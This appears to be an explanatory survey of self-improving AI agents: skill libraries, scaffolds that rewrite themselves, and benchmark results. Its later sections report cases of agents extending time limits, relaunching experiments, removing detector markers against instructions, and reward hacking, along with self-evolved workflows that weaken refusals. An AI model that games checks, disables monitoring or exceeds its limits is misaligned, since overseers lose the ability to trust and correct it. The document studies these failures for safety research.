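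In the third stage, a model writes a combined skill that covers when to use it, what to do, and when to avoid it. The agent then repeats every task that the combined skill's lessons came from. If it solves them all, SkillCommit adds the skill to the library. If it solves only some, SkillCommit may narrow the skill to those tasks and test it again. Otherwise, SkillCommit rejects the change and keeps the old skill and the separate patch. In one run on legal questions, a skill grew from two source tasks to five over several versions. Three attempts to add a sixth failed this test, so the five-task version stayed in use.

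When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote and used the skills, SkillCommit raised its average score on six sets of tasks from 68.2% to 87.8%, while the best competing method reached 73.7%. On questions about airline baggage-style rules, SkillCommit and an older method called ExpeL each corrected 24 wrong answers, but ExpeL also turned 8 right answers wrong and SkillCommit did not turn any wrong. On the basketball questions, the agent answered 32 of 45 correctly with the full method and 22 without the third-stage replay.

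Replay takes time because the agent has to redo old work for each proposed change. *EVISKILL* (2026) repeats only the part of a task that the change affects, which cut the number of replayed steps by about two thirds.

These results depend on tasks with known right answers, and He and Yang acknowledge that replay covers only the cases an agent has already encountered. Replay also checks only correctness. If the software company checked only whether the new version reached the live servers, a deployment skill that skipped the tests would pass every replay.

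### Whether self-written skills help their authors

Skills that people write and select usually help. In the latest version of *SkillsBench*, which has 87 practical tasks, these skills raised the average success rate across 18 combinations of model and scaffold from 33.9% to 50.5%. Li and colleagues also asked three agents to write their own skills. One session read the task and wrote skills without solving it, and a fresh session then attempted the task with only those skills. All three agents did worse than with no skills.

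Lin and colleagues used a different order on 75 of the tasks. Their agents first attempted each task, then made a skill from a usable record of the attempt, and then repeated the task with that skill. All their agents ran on GPT-5.5, and all three that wrote skills improved.

| Experiment | Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: skill written before any attempt | Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
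| | Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| | Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |
| Lin and colleagues: skill written after an attempt | Claude Code with GPT-5.5 | 42.4% | 44.3% | 56.2% |
| | Codex with GPT-5.5 | 44.8% | 47.5% | 57.6% |
| | MUSE-Autoskill with GPT-5.5 | 47.0% | 53.4% | 59.7% |

Codex with GPT-5.5 lost 11.3 points in one experiment and gained 2.7 in the other. The tasks and scoring differ somewhat, but the contrast suggests that an agent needs experience of a task before it can write a useful skill for it. An earlier version of *SkillsBench*, cited in *SoK* (2026), found an average loss of 1.3 points. Since the versions differ, the larger losses in the latest one don't show that agents have become worse at writing skills.

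The gains that Lin and colleagues report come from 47 of the 75 tasks. On those, MUSE-Autoskill's own skills raised its score from 74.9% to 85.2%, slightly above the 81.2% it reached with human-written ones, and cut the typical run from 729 seconds to 435. It produced no usable skill for the other 28 tasks. Their figures imply that it scored zero on these without skills, and it scored about 24% with human-written ones. Its own skills thus made it faster and more reliable only at tasks it could already do, at least sometimes. Lin and colleagues also tested each skill on the same task it came from, which is easier than helping with a new one.

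Skills can work better when they are optimized repeatedly than when an agent generates them once. In *Skill∞* (2026), an agent succeeded on 45.5% of *SkillsBench* tasks with no skills, 42.9% with skills it had simply generated, 60.7% with skills that the method had optimized over many rounds, and 56.4% with human-written skills. But more rounds do not always help. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* cites an experiment in which accuracy rose and then fell over four rounds of revision.

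Writing a skill also uses time that the agent could spend on the task. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) gave agents twelve turns to write, reload and apply a skill for financial work, and they did worse than with pretested skills and programs. In a smaller follow-up, scores were 0.039 higher than with no skill (plausible range 0.015 to 0.064). In *SkillsBench*, one Claude Code run spent so long writing its skill that it never submitted an answer, although it had produced a correct one along the way.

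Agents often never use the skills they write. Li and colleagues examined twelve runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, and in ten of them the second session never opened or mentioned the skills from the first. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) lists following a skill too rigidly among the main causes of failure, along with retrieving the wrong skill and applying a skill in the wrong context.

One task in *SkillsBench* asked for the mass of an object from a 3D scan. The first session wrote a skill with a firm warning that the scan's coordinates were in millimeters, and included a script that converted them. Two later runs used the script, and their answers were wrong by a factor of a thousand. The mistake was understandable, since the task's scoring now accepts the millimeter reading as well. But the later runs had the same weights as the first session and could have examined the scan themselves.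 Instead they accepted the stored claim with no record of how the first session had reached it.

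## How coding agents rewrite their own scaffolds

The agents described so far added skills to scaffolds that people had written. A coding agent can also edit the scaffold itself, because the scaffold is a program.

Systems that do this share a basic loop:

1. A model reads the scaffold's code, often with records of past failures, and proposes an edit.
2. A surrounding program applies the edit to a copy of the agent and runs that copy on test tasks.
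3. An acceptance gate, the test that decides whether to keep an edit, admits or rejects the new version.
4. The loop starts again from a version that passed.

In the notation introduced earlier, with weights W and stored artifacts A, the task is now to improve A, and the result is a new set of artifacts:

A′ = f(W, A, "improve A")

The gate decides what happens to A′. The weights stay the same however many times the loop runs.

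### From proof to testing

The idea of a program that rewrites itself is older than language models. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a theoretical machine that may change its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who studied formulas that refer to themselves.

A Gödel machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world, for example by steering a robot, and collects rewards. The other searches for proofs. It reasons from axioms, statements it takes as true, which describe the hardware, the machine's own code, the cost of each computation and whatever its designers know about its surroundings. It tries out possible rewrites together with proofs about them, until it proves a statement of this form:

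u(switch now) > u(don't switch now)

Here u is the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime. Once the machine has the proof, it runs the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later. The right-hand side includes the value of that possibility, so the proof also shows that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber therefore calls such a change globally optimal, given the axioms and the definition of reward. The machine can even change its goal, but only if it can prove that the new goal is better by the standard of the old one. This condition would also protect a goal that its designers had got wrong.

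Requiring proof excludes some real improvements. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a machine with limited time and memory will also miss improvements whose proofs are too long. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), Schmidhuber wrote that practical implementations did not yet exist.

Proving that an edit will help is even harder for an agent built on a language model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that gains a tool for running tests. The tool seems useful, but its effect depends on the model's training and the task, so it may help in one setup and confuse the agent in another. A proof would need axioms that predict how the model will respond to the tool, and nobody knows how to write them. Practical systems therefore make the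 edit and test the result, but the tests cover only the tasks and qualities that a developer chose to measure.

### STOP, an improver that works on itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built an early practical system. Its scaffold is a short program called an improver. The improver I receives a solution s, which is usually a piece of code, a function u that scores solutions, and access to a language model L. It returns a new solution, ideally one with a higher score:

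s′ = I(u, s, L)

The first version, called the seed improver, asks the model for several improved versions of s, scores each one, and returns the best.

Since the improver is also code, it can be given its own code to improve. That requires a way to score improvers. STOP uses the average score of the solutions that an improver produces on a set of tasks D:

û(I) = (1/|D|) · Σ u(I(u, s, L))

In round t, the current improver works on itself:

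I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

Suppose the seed improver's solutions score 60% on average. The improver prompts the model for several new improvers and runs each on the tasks. One produces solutions that average 68%, so it becomes I_1. In the next round, I_1 uses its own search method to find its successor.

Zelikman and colleagues tested STOP mainly on a problem called learning parity with noise. Each ten-bit string has a label that records whether the number of ones in certain positions, which the program isn't told, is odd or even. Some labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the correct labels for new strings. With GPT-4, average performance on new instances rose over the first three rounds of self-editing, but it fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.

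GPT-4 proposed several established search methods, including genetic algorithms, which combine and vary the best solutions found so far. One improved version kept its three best solutions and sometimes explored new directions instead of refining them. Zelikman and colleagues applied an improver from the fourth round to five other problems without further editing. It did better than the seed improver on all five, though the gains varied widely. On a standard problem of satisfying many logical conditions at once, it scored 75.1%, compared with 21.2% for the seed improver, but on a problem of assigning facilities to locations it scored only 22.1%, compared with 20.6%. While editing the improver, GPT-4 was given the improver's code and a general description of its score, but not the parity problem, so its strategies could plausibly work elsewhere.

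STOP has a weak acceptance gate because it adopts whatever the current improver returns. The seed improver compares candidates before returning one, but that comparison is part of the code the model rewrites, so a later improver may choose badly and scores don't have to rise in every round. The scoring function stays outside the editable code, and Zelikman and colleagues moved the description of resource limits outside it too, after later improvers had dropped it from their prompts.

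### The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the loop to a complete coding agent and keeps many versions of the agent. It replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with a process modeled on natural selection, in which agents produce altered copies of themselves and better agents tend to have more descendants.

The system starts with one simple agent. Its model can run commands and use an editor that displays or overwrites whole files. Each run then produces 80 new agents, one at a time or a few in parallel, through the following steps:

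1. **Selection.** The system picks a parent from the archive, which contains every working agent so far.
2. **Diagnosis.** OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, including the hidden tests for that task. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
3. **Self-edit.** The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carries out the request in a copy of its own code. The copy is its child.
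4. **Evaluation.** The child attempts 10 coding tasks and, if it can still edit code, up to 50 more. On one of the two benchmarks, the strongest agents then attempt another 140.
5. **Acceptance.** The child enters the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase.

In the first step, each agent's chance of becoming a parent depends on its score and on how many children it already has. If α is the share of tasks an agent solved and n is its number of working children, its weight is

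w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

The first factor favors high scores, and the second favors agents that the system has rarely used. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. For an archive of three invented agents, the calculation looks like this:

| Agent | Score (α) | Working children (n) | Weight (w) | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
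| A | 50% | 4 | 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.27 × 1.00 = 0.27 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.05 × 1.00 = 0.05 | 11% |

Agent B is the most likely parent even though A scores higher, because A has already had four chances to produce something better. Every agent with less than a perfect score, including C, has some chance of being chosen.

The gate in the last step doesn't require a child to outscore its parent. Scores affect which agents have descendants and which one the researchers pick at the end, but a low-scoring agent stays in the archive if it can still edit code. Zhang and colleagues allow this because a useful idea may at first make an agent worse. In one run, the agents from iterations 4 and 56 scored below their parents, and the best final agent descended from both. A stricter gate would also depend more on luck, because on 60 tasks, chance typically moves a score near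 40% by about six points in either direction.

Admitting weak agents also lets in harmful edits that don't disable the agent. Later agents can inherit these edits, which will spread if the agents' other improvements raise their scores.

### What raised the scores

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on two coding benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks, an agent receives a software project and a problem report, and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. Polyglot has smaller tasks in six programming languages. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for SWE-bench and OpenAI's o3-mini for Polyglot.

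On SWE-bench, the best agent solved 50.0% of its tasks, up from 20.0% for the original agent. The best open source agent that the benchmark's organizers had checked by April 2025 solved 51.0% of the same tasks. Three comparisons removed parts of the system:

| Version | How it differs | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | No edits | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | | 50.0% | 38.0% |
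| No self-improvement | The original agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | Each working child replaces its parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Best agent only | The highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

On SWE-bench, the system gained 19 points when the original agent wrote every edit, and another 11 when the improved agents edited themselves. Agents' getting better at improving themselves therefore accounts for only part of the gain. Without the archive, the gain almost disappeared, because one poor edit became the starting point for everything after it. Poor edits were common even in the full system, where only 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code. The share was 32.5% in the versions without self-improvement or the archive.

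The headline scores probably overstate the gains. The system picks the best of many agents partly by their scores on a set of tasks, so the winner may have been lucky or may suit those tasks unusually well. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The original agent's score barely changed, at 14.2%, so the measured gain fell from 24 points to 16.5. The SWE-bench score of 50.0% comes from 200 tasks that were also used in selecting the agent, and there is no corresponding score for all 500.

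Some of the improvement clearly carried over to the other benchmark. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which wasn't used in its development. Transfer was weaker in the other direction, with the best Polyglot agent scoring 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the original. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its success there didn't depend on one lucky run. Repeating the SWE-bench run would have been expensive, because each run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. The two main comparisons cost about $10,000 each, so the full system also used more computing power.

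The benchmark has lost much of its standing since then. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, had tests that rejected correct solutions, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified* in September 2026. These problems make 50.0% a poor measure of the agent's ability at real programming. They matter less for the rise from 20.0%, because the original and edited agents used the same model.

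### Edits in the best agent

One of the system's edits in its best SWE-bench agent changed how the model can view and modify files. The original editor could only show a whole file or overwrite it. The new one can show selected lines and replace an exact piece of text, provided that text appears only once. The edit also removed the command for overwriting an existing file, so the model now has to use another tool to do that.

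Another edit handles conversations that grow too long for the context window. The scaffold has a model summarize the older messages and keeps the two most recent ones in full. The model then has only the summary of the older messages and can't check it against the originals.

Another edit added a check that runs when the model finishes. If the model changed no files, or only test files, the scaffold restores the project and makes the model try again, up to three attempts in all. The new prompt includes a note that earlier attempts failed and a request for changes to the main source code. Other edits had the agent produce several solutions and ask a model to choose the best.

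The retry rule suits SWE-bench, where solving a task means changing the source code. In ordinary work, a reported bug may be a misunderstanding, and the right response may be to change nothing. If a developer retrained the model to recognize such reports and leave the code alone, the scaffold would treat its correct answer as a failure. The model could give the same answer three times, but each time the scaffold would prompt it to edit the code, contrary to its new training.

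This edit contains an assumption, taken from the benchmark, about what counts as a good answer. It doesn't look dangerous, though, and someone reading the code would probably see it as a sensible way to catch incomplete work.

### Later systems that change the search or the editor

The Darwin Gödel Machine lets agents edit themselves but keeps its method of searching among them fixed. The later Huxley-Gödel Machine changes that search by scoring an agent on how well its descendants perform. This matters because an agent can be good at coding tasks without being good at producing better agents, and a mediocre agent can have excellent descendants, as the ones from iterations 4 and 56 did.

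*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) addresses another limit. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the diagnosis step, which tells each agent what to improve, and the agents can't change it. They can still get better at editing themselves, because editing an agent is a coding task and they are practicing coding. But getting better at other kinds of work, such as writing poetry, doesn't necessarily make an agent better at rewriting its own code.

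A hyperagent is a single editable program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits both the task agent and itself. The first meta agent's only instruction is to modify any part of the codebase. It has access to the earlier agents and their results, and it chooses what to change. As before, the system keeps an archive, and it adds a new hyperagent if the code runs.

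Zhang and colleagues ran each experiment five times and reported the median. On the full Polyglot benchmark, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 14.2% to 30.7%. Editing the editor gave hyperagents an advantage in other kinds of work, such as predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing reward functions, which score a simulated robot's performance during training.

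| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, designed for coding | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by people | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |

The original agent scored zero on paper decisions because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the rise in score came from learning the right format. The difference between hyperagents and the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine wasn't statistically significant, but hyperagents reached that level without people redesigning the diagnosis step for each task.

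Zhang and colleagues also tested which part of the hyperagents accounted for the improvement. They took hyperagents from the paper and robot runs and used them on a new task, grading solutions to very difficult math problems. They kept the meta agent fixed and gave it 50 rounds to produce better task agents. The gain in score was 0.000 with the original meta agent and task agent, 0.100 with only the task agent transferred, 0.620 with only the meta agent transferred, and 0.630 with both transferred. Almost all the benefit therefore came from the code and notes that the meta agent used to make edits.

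Some hyperagents added a program that recorded scores over time and showed whether recent changes were helping. Others added a memory of lessons from earlier rounds. In one note, a hyperagent wrote that version 55 was the most accurate judge of papers but too harsh, and suggested combining its reasoning with the better balance of version 64. According to a later note, a correction had gone too far, and the agent now accepted 94% of papers. This record-keeping was part of the scaffold, and none of these systems had trained the model to do it.

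The head start from transferred code mattered less over time. When hyperagents could edit everything for 200 rounds, those that began with it reached 0.640 on math grading and those that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Deleting a useful scaffold may therefore only delay its return if the same model can keep editing and the same tests reward the result. Voyager similarly worked out procedures again after losing its skill library.

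### Where the gains are stored

The practical systems differ in what they can edit and how they decide what to keep, but none of them changes the model's weights.

| System | What it can edit | When it keeps an edit | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine (theoretical) | Any of its software | It proves that switching now is better than not switching | Hardware |
| STOP | The improver | The current improver returns it | Weights, scoring function, tasks |
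| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's tools, prompts and other code | The agent runs and can still edit code | Weights, tasks, diagnosis, parent selection |
| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent | The program runs | Weights, scoring, tasks, number of rounds, and parent selection in the main experiments |

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper suggests that later versions could rewrite their own training programs, and so change their weights, but leaves this for future work because training a model takes so much computation.

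Because the model's weights are fixed, any lasting gain has to be in the scaffold, which stores the edits that the system kept. Restoring the original scaffold around Claude 3.5 Sonnet would return the agent to solving about 20% of the SWE-bench tasks. STOP's failures with weaker models suggest that the scaffold still needs a model capable of writing and using the edits. The Darwin Gödel Machine's edits also raised scores, by varying amounts, when a different model ran the agent.

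Retraining the model leaves every scaffold edit in place, whether useful or harmful, but makes the evidence for those edits out of date. The gate tested A′ with the old weights, and nothing in the loop tests it with the new ones until somebody reruns the evaluation. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe the reverse gap, in which the scaffold changes between tests of the model.

Retesting can miss safety problems because an agent can score higher on a benchmark while becoming less safe in ways the benchmark doesn't cover. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-editing could amplify such problems. They found no harmful behavior in their own agents, which ran in isolated environments with strict time limits. They suggest including safety in the evaluation, and also consider building a component that the agent can't modify and that can evaluate and stop the rest of the system.

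## Agents that edited their time limits and checks

Most of the scaffold edits described so far were attempts to do the task better. In a few well-known cases, an agent instead changed a limit on its work or a check on its results. Whether such an edit could survive retraining depends on which file the agent changed and who uses it afterwards.

### The AI Scientist's experiment file

The AI Scientist is a system that carries out small machine learning studies and writes them up as papers. In *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) ran it with several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave it a working experiment as a template, such as code that trains a small language model on Shakespeare. For each research idea, the system used a coding assistant called Aider to edit the template, then ran the edited code. If the experiment failed or took too long, Aider received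 the error and could rewrite the code, up to four times.

Lu and colleagues reported three kinds of unwanted edit. In one run, the system added a command to the experiment file that launched the file again, and processes multiplied until someone intervened by hand. In another, it changed the code to save a checkpoint (a copy of the network) at every training update, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage. When some experiments exceeded the time limit, it tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster.

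Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that helped develop the system, wrote in a blog post that it had tried to modify "its own code". A news report reposted on Slashdot used the same phrase. Another copy of the report, CIRICS's *Research AI model unexpectedly attempts to modify its own code*, has "its own experiment code" in the text, but describes the experiment file as controlling how the system operates. These accounts run together three things:

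- **The experiment file** contained the study. The system's job was to edit it.
- **The runner** was the program that started each experiment and returned errors to Aider.
- **The model** wrote the edits. Its weights stayed the same.

### What the screenshots can settle

The post *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger* treats the edits as an early example of instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same useful things, such as computing power and their own survival. In the LessWrong comments, nostalgebraist disagreed after comparing Sakana's screenshots with the released code. The time-limit edit appeared to be in the experiment file, since it used a variable name found in the released templates. The released system keeps its time limit in the runner, which the model can't edit, and the released instructions don't mention the limit.

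Nostalgebraist attributed the relaunch to confusing instructions. The prompt said that "we will run" the experiment with a certain command, and that the model's change must use that command's format. The model could have taken this to mean that its code should run the command. This reading fits the model's explanation in the screenshot, which was that the new line would start the next experiment when the current one finished. Nostalgebraist considered the constant saving of checkpoints merely wasteful.

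The screenshots show that the model proposed raising a time limit, apparently in a file it had permission to edit. They don't match any of the released logs, and none of the released templates contains a time limit of this kind, so the incident may have involved an earlier version. That version might have included a warning against changing the limit. Raising the limit in the experiment file may also have had no effect, since the runner could have enforced a separate one.

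Lu and colleagues describe the edit as bypassing a constraint that the experimenter had imposed. They intended the limit as a constraint, but the published material doesn't show that the model knew this. They also acknowledge that the system had little sandboxing (isolation of the code it ran) and recommend making it much stricter. The incident supports that advice and also supports keeping limits outside the files an agent may edit, but it doesn't establish that the system rewrote the program that ran it.

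*Nature* published an article on the system in 2026, according to UBC Computer Science's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research*. A preprint with the same title as the article, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), lists limitations such as underdeveloped ideas, faulty implementations and inaccurate citations. Its limitations section mentions neither the relaunch nor the time limit. In one mode, the newer system also writes the starting script itself. The model would then have written any time limit inside that script, so a limit that has to hold would need to be in the runner.

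### The Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold, provides a clearer case of an agent disabling a check. Its agents sometimes falsely reported running a project's tests and wrote text that looked like the tests' output. This invented output stayed in the context, where the model could later treat it as evidence that its code worked.

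The developers asked the system to reduce this behavior and scored its attempts with an automatic detector that relied on markers in the agent's records of tool use. Some versions of the agent made real progress, but one earned a perfect score by removing the code that recorded the markers, so the detector had nothing to find. It did this despite instructions not to change the markers.

The developers read this as objective hacking, in which a system raises its score without solving the underlying problem. The evidence is stronger than in the AI Scientist's case because the instruction was explicit and the agent edited its own scaffold. But this is a single example from a small test, so it doesn't show how often such edits occur. Zelikman and colleagues measured a related behavior in STOP, the self-editing improver, and found that well under 1% of GPT-4's proposals disabled a flag meant to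 keep generated code in a sandbox.

### How often scores and real results diverge

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 study by four researchers at the company Weco AI, measured a broader problem called reward hacking, in which an agent improves its score without improving the work the score is meant to measure. Despite the title, the agents edited code for assigned tasks and did not edit their own scaffolds. *SpecBench*, a follow-up by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), reprints the full study as an appendix.

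The agents saw a public score while they worked, and the researchers judged the result by a private one. In 43 Kernel-Bench tasks, agents rewrote kernels, small programs that run particular calculations on a graphics processor. The public score measured how fast a kernel ran alone, and the private score measured how fast a whole model trained with the kernel inside it. The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the kernel became faster alone but training did not speed up, or the private test failed. In ten ALE-Bench tasks, on problems such as scheduling and packing, the public score used a limited set of test cases and the private score used the full set.

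Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted every task three times in each of five setups, with 100 rounds of editing per attempt. Overall, 73.8% of the Kernel-Bench results and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench results counted as reward hacking. On Kernel-Bench, the gap between success on the public and private scores widened from 26.4 percentage points after 10 rounds to 57.8 after 100.

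In four of the setups, the model reviewed its own edits and scores for signs of reward hacking. Three of these ran the reviews at random, and the fourth ran one whenever a result beat the best public score so far. The table shows the share of results that counted as reward hacking.

| When the model reviewed its work | Kernel-Bench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After about 10% of rounds | 81.6% | 39.8% |
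| After about 15% of rounds | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After about 20% of rounds | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing after each new best score gave the best result on Kernel-Bench and the worst on ALE-Bench. Random reviews helped on Kernel-Bench at 15% but not at 10% or 20%, so the improvement may not be reliable. These results show that a model's review of its own work is a poor substitute for a better test.

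The reward hacking rates can include results that aren't cheating in the everyday sense. For example, a kernel might be legitimately faster but do such a small part of the work that training takes just as long. On ALE-Bench, the label means a solution fit the visible cases too closely. Some edits are more clearly exploits, such as the researchers' example of disabling gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust a model's weights.

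The follow-up study found a similar mixture. In SpecBench, agents build programs such as databases and compilers, using visible tests of individual features. Hidden tests then check whether the features work together. One agent produced a 2,900-line program that memorized the test inputs instead of compiling them. A gap between visible and hidden test results can also appear without memorization. A C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote outside this study, under continuous human supervision, passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs. The tests used during its development had covered only valid programs.

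*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI, 2026) describes AIDE², another agent that rewrites its own scaffold. It keeps an edit only if the new agent's solutions score better on data that the agent never sees. On 38 kernel tests that were not used to choose the edits, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% (about 21 cases) for the first agent to 32% (about 12) for the last, compared with 39% for a human-developed agent. Srikanth and colleagues could not identify which edits caused the fall. One edit that looked relevant, a rule against picking solutions with lucky high scores, had never changed which solution the agent picked.

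The final AIDE² agent also contains an edit to a check. One task's scoring script crashed on every test case whenever one failed, and the agent added a patch to prevent this. Srikanth and colleagues regard the patch as a repair and note that the system could have exploited the fault instead. The repair could also have raised the agent's score, because one failure no longer invalidated the other results. Selection by score can therefore favor useful changes to checks as well as harmful ones.

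### Which edits could reach a retrained model

None of these studies retrained a model after an edit and tested it again, but where each edit was stored gives a good indication of what would have happened if they had.

| Edit | Whether it lasted beyond the run | Whether a retrained model would inherit it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist's longer time limit | Only in the files saved from that run | Only if someone reused those files |
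| AI Scientist's relaunching script | The processes continued until someone intervened | It would not need to, because the script ran without the model |
| Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers | Yes, in that version of the agent and any descendants that kept the edit | Yes, if it ran in one of those versions |
| Kernels that scored well only in public tests | Yes, if someone kept the code | Yes, if its work used that code |
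| AIDE²'s patch to a scoring script | Yes, in the final agent | Yes |

Each AI Scientist study began again from a template, so an edit in one study didn't normally carry over to the next. Within a study, the system could build on the edited file across several experiments.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's edit could have a more serious effect, because it removes the evidence a developer would use to judge the retraining. If the developer trains the model to stop inventing test results and then checks it inside the edited scaffold, the detector will find no invented results, whether or not the training worked. The developer would need to restore the markers, or test the model in a clean scaffold, before trusting the score.

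### Pressure from scores and errors

Selection by score can explain all of these edits without any wish for self-preservation. Suppose a system tries ten changes to an agent. Nine improve the agent's work, and each raises its score by at most 3 points. The tenth leaves the work unchanged but disables a check that had been deducting 10 points from its score. If the system keeps the highest-scoring version, it will keep the tenth change. More rounds give the system more chances to find such a change, which is consistent with the widening gap on Kernel-Bench.

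*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects similar cases from systems with no plausible interest in survival. In one, researchers used simulated evolution to design a circuit that would produce a steady signal. The winning circuit worked as a radio receiver, amplifying waves from nearby computers. Those waves stayed stable just long enough to satisfy a two-millisecond measurement. In another, agents learning to fight battles in the game StarCraft II left the area in which they controlled their units. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought for them, which increased their reward. Giving up control in this way is the opposite of what a drive for power would suggest.

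An error message prompted the AI Scientist to edit its time limit. The system had to repair code that had failed or run out of time, and raising the limit is one possible repair. In other runs, it created a results folder that the researchers had forgotten to create. Without further instructions, a system can treat both a missing folder and a short time limit as faults to fix. A higher limit would have given more time to the experiment, not to the model, which had already finished writing the code. The relaunch created more copies of the experiment script but didn't copy the model.

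To find evidence of something more, researchers would have to separate an agent's score from its continued operation. They could put two time limits in files the agent can edit and clearly tell it to leave both alone. One would stop its experiments. The other would end its session after its final score was fixed, when running longer could no longer help with the task. If the agent changed only the first limit, trying to score well would be enough to explain the edit. That explanation would be much weaker if the agent repeatedly changed the second limit, especially if it accepted a lower score to do so. Hiding the edit, or restoring it after the developer had removed it and explained why, would also suggest more than an attempt to finish the task.

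Training on tasks with exploitable scores may also teach a model a wider tendency to misbehave. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes training Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on many such coding tasks to see what else they would learn. As the title indicates, the models learned to reward hack but did not become egregiously misaligned. A tendency learned this way would be in the model's weights, so retraining could reduce it.

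## How unsafe procedures enter a skill library

Many systems judge a skill only by whether it helped complete a task, so an agent can save a harmful procedure without trying to cheat a test. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call self-improvement that leads to unintended harm "misevolution". They found it in agents that changed their tools, memory or workflow, and in models trained on data they had generated.

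### Flaws in self-written tools and workflows

To test tools, Shao and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of similar tasks, each built around a different type of security flaw. The first task in a pair was an ordinary request that could lead the agent to write a tool, such as a program that unpacks an archive into a folder. The second asked for the same kind of work in a situation where a careless tool could do damage, such as unpacking an archive that contains a file designed to be written outside the chosen folder.

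Across eight models, the agent handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. The rates ranged from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also judged the results, to 76% for GPT-4o. The tool was flawed in 34.5% of all cases. In another 31.0%, the tool was sound, but the agent left out a check the new task required. Retraining could teach a model to add the missing check, but it would not fix the flawed tools.

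These rates don't show how much the stored tools added to the risk, because an agent that wrote new code for the second task might have made the same mistakes. Another example from the study depends more clearly on reuse. An agent wrote a tool that removed names, phone numbers and similar details from customer records. The agent later used it on medical records, where the remaining ages and postal codes could still identify patients. The tool had suited its original purpose, but it included no warning about using it for other purposes.

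Agents can also bring in unsafe tools from outside. Shao and colleagues made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, then asked agents to turn them into tools. The most cautious of six models refused only 7.3% of the time. When told to judge each project's safety first, it refused 69.0% of the time, so its low refusal rate was largely due to not checking.

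A change of workflow can weaken refusals even when no part of the workflow mentions anything harmful. Shao and colleagues ran AFlow, a system that searches for better ways to organize calls to a model, on coding problems for 20 rounds. The workflow started as a single call and ended as three separate attempts followed by a step that chose among them. The refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of requests that produced the harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. Shao and colleagues trace the change to the choosing step, which preferred more detailed answers, and a more detailed answer to a harmful request does more harm. Adding a safety reminder to that step raised the refusal rate only to 13.1%.

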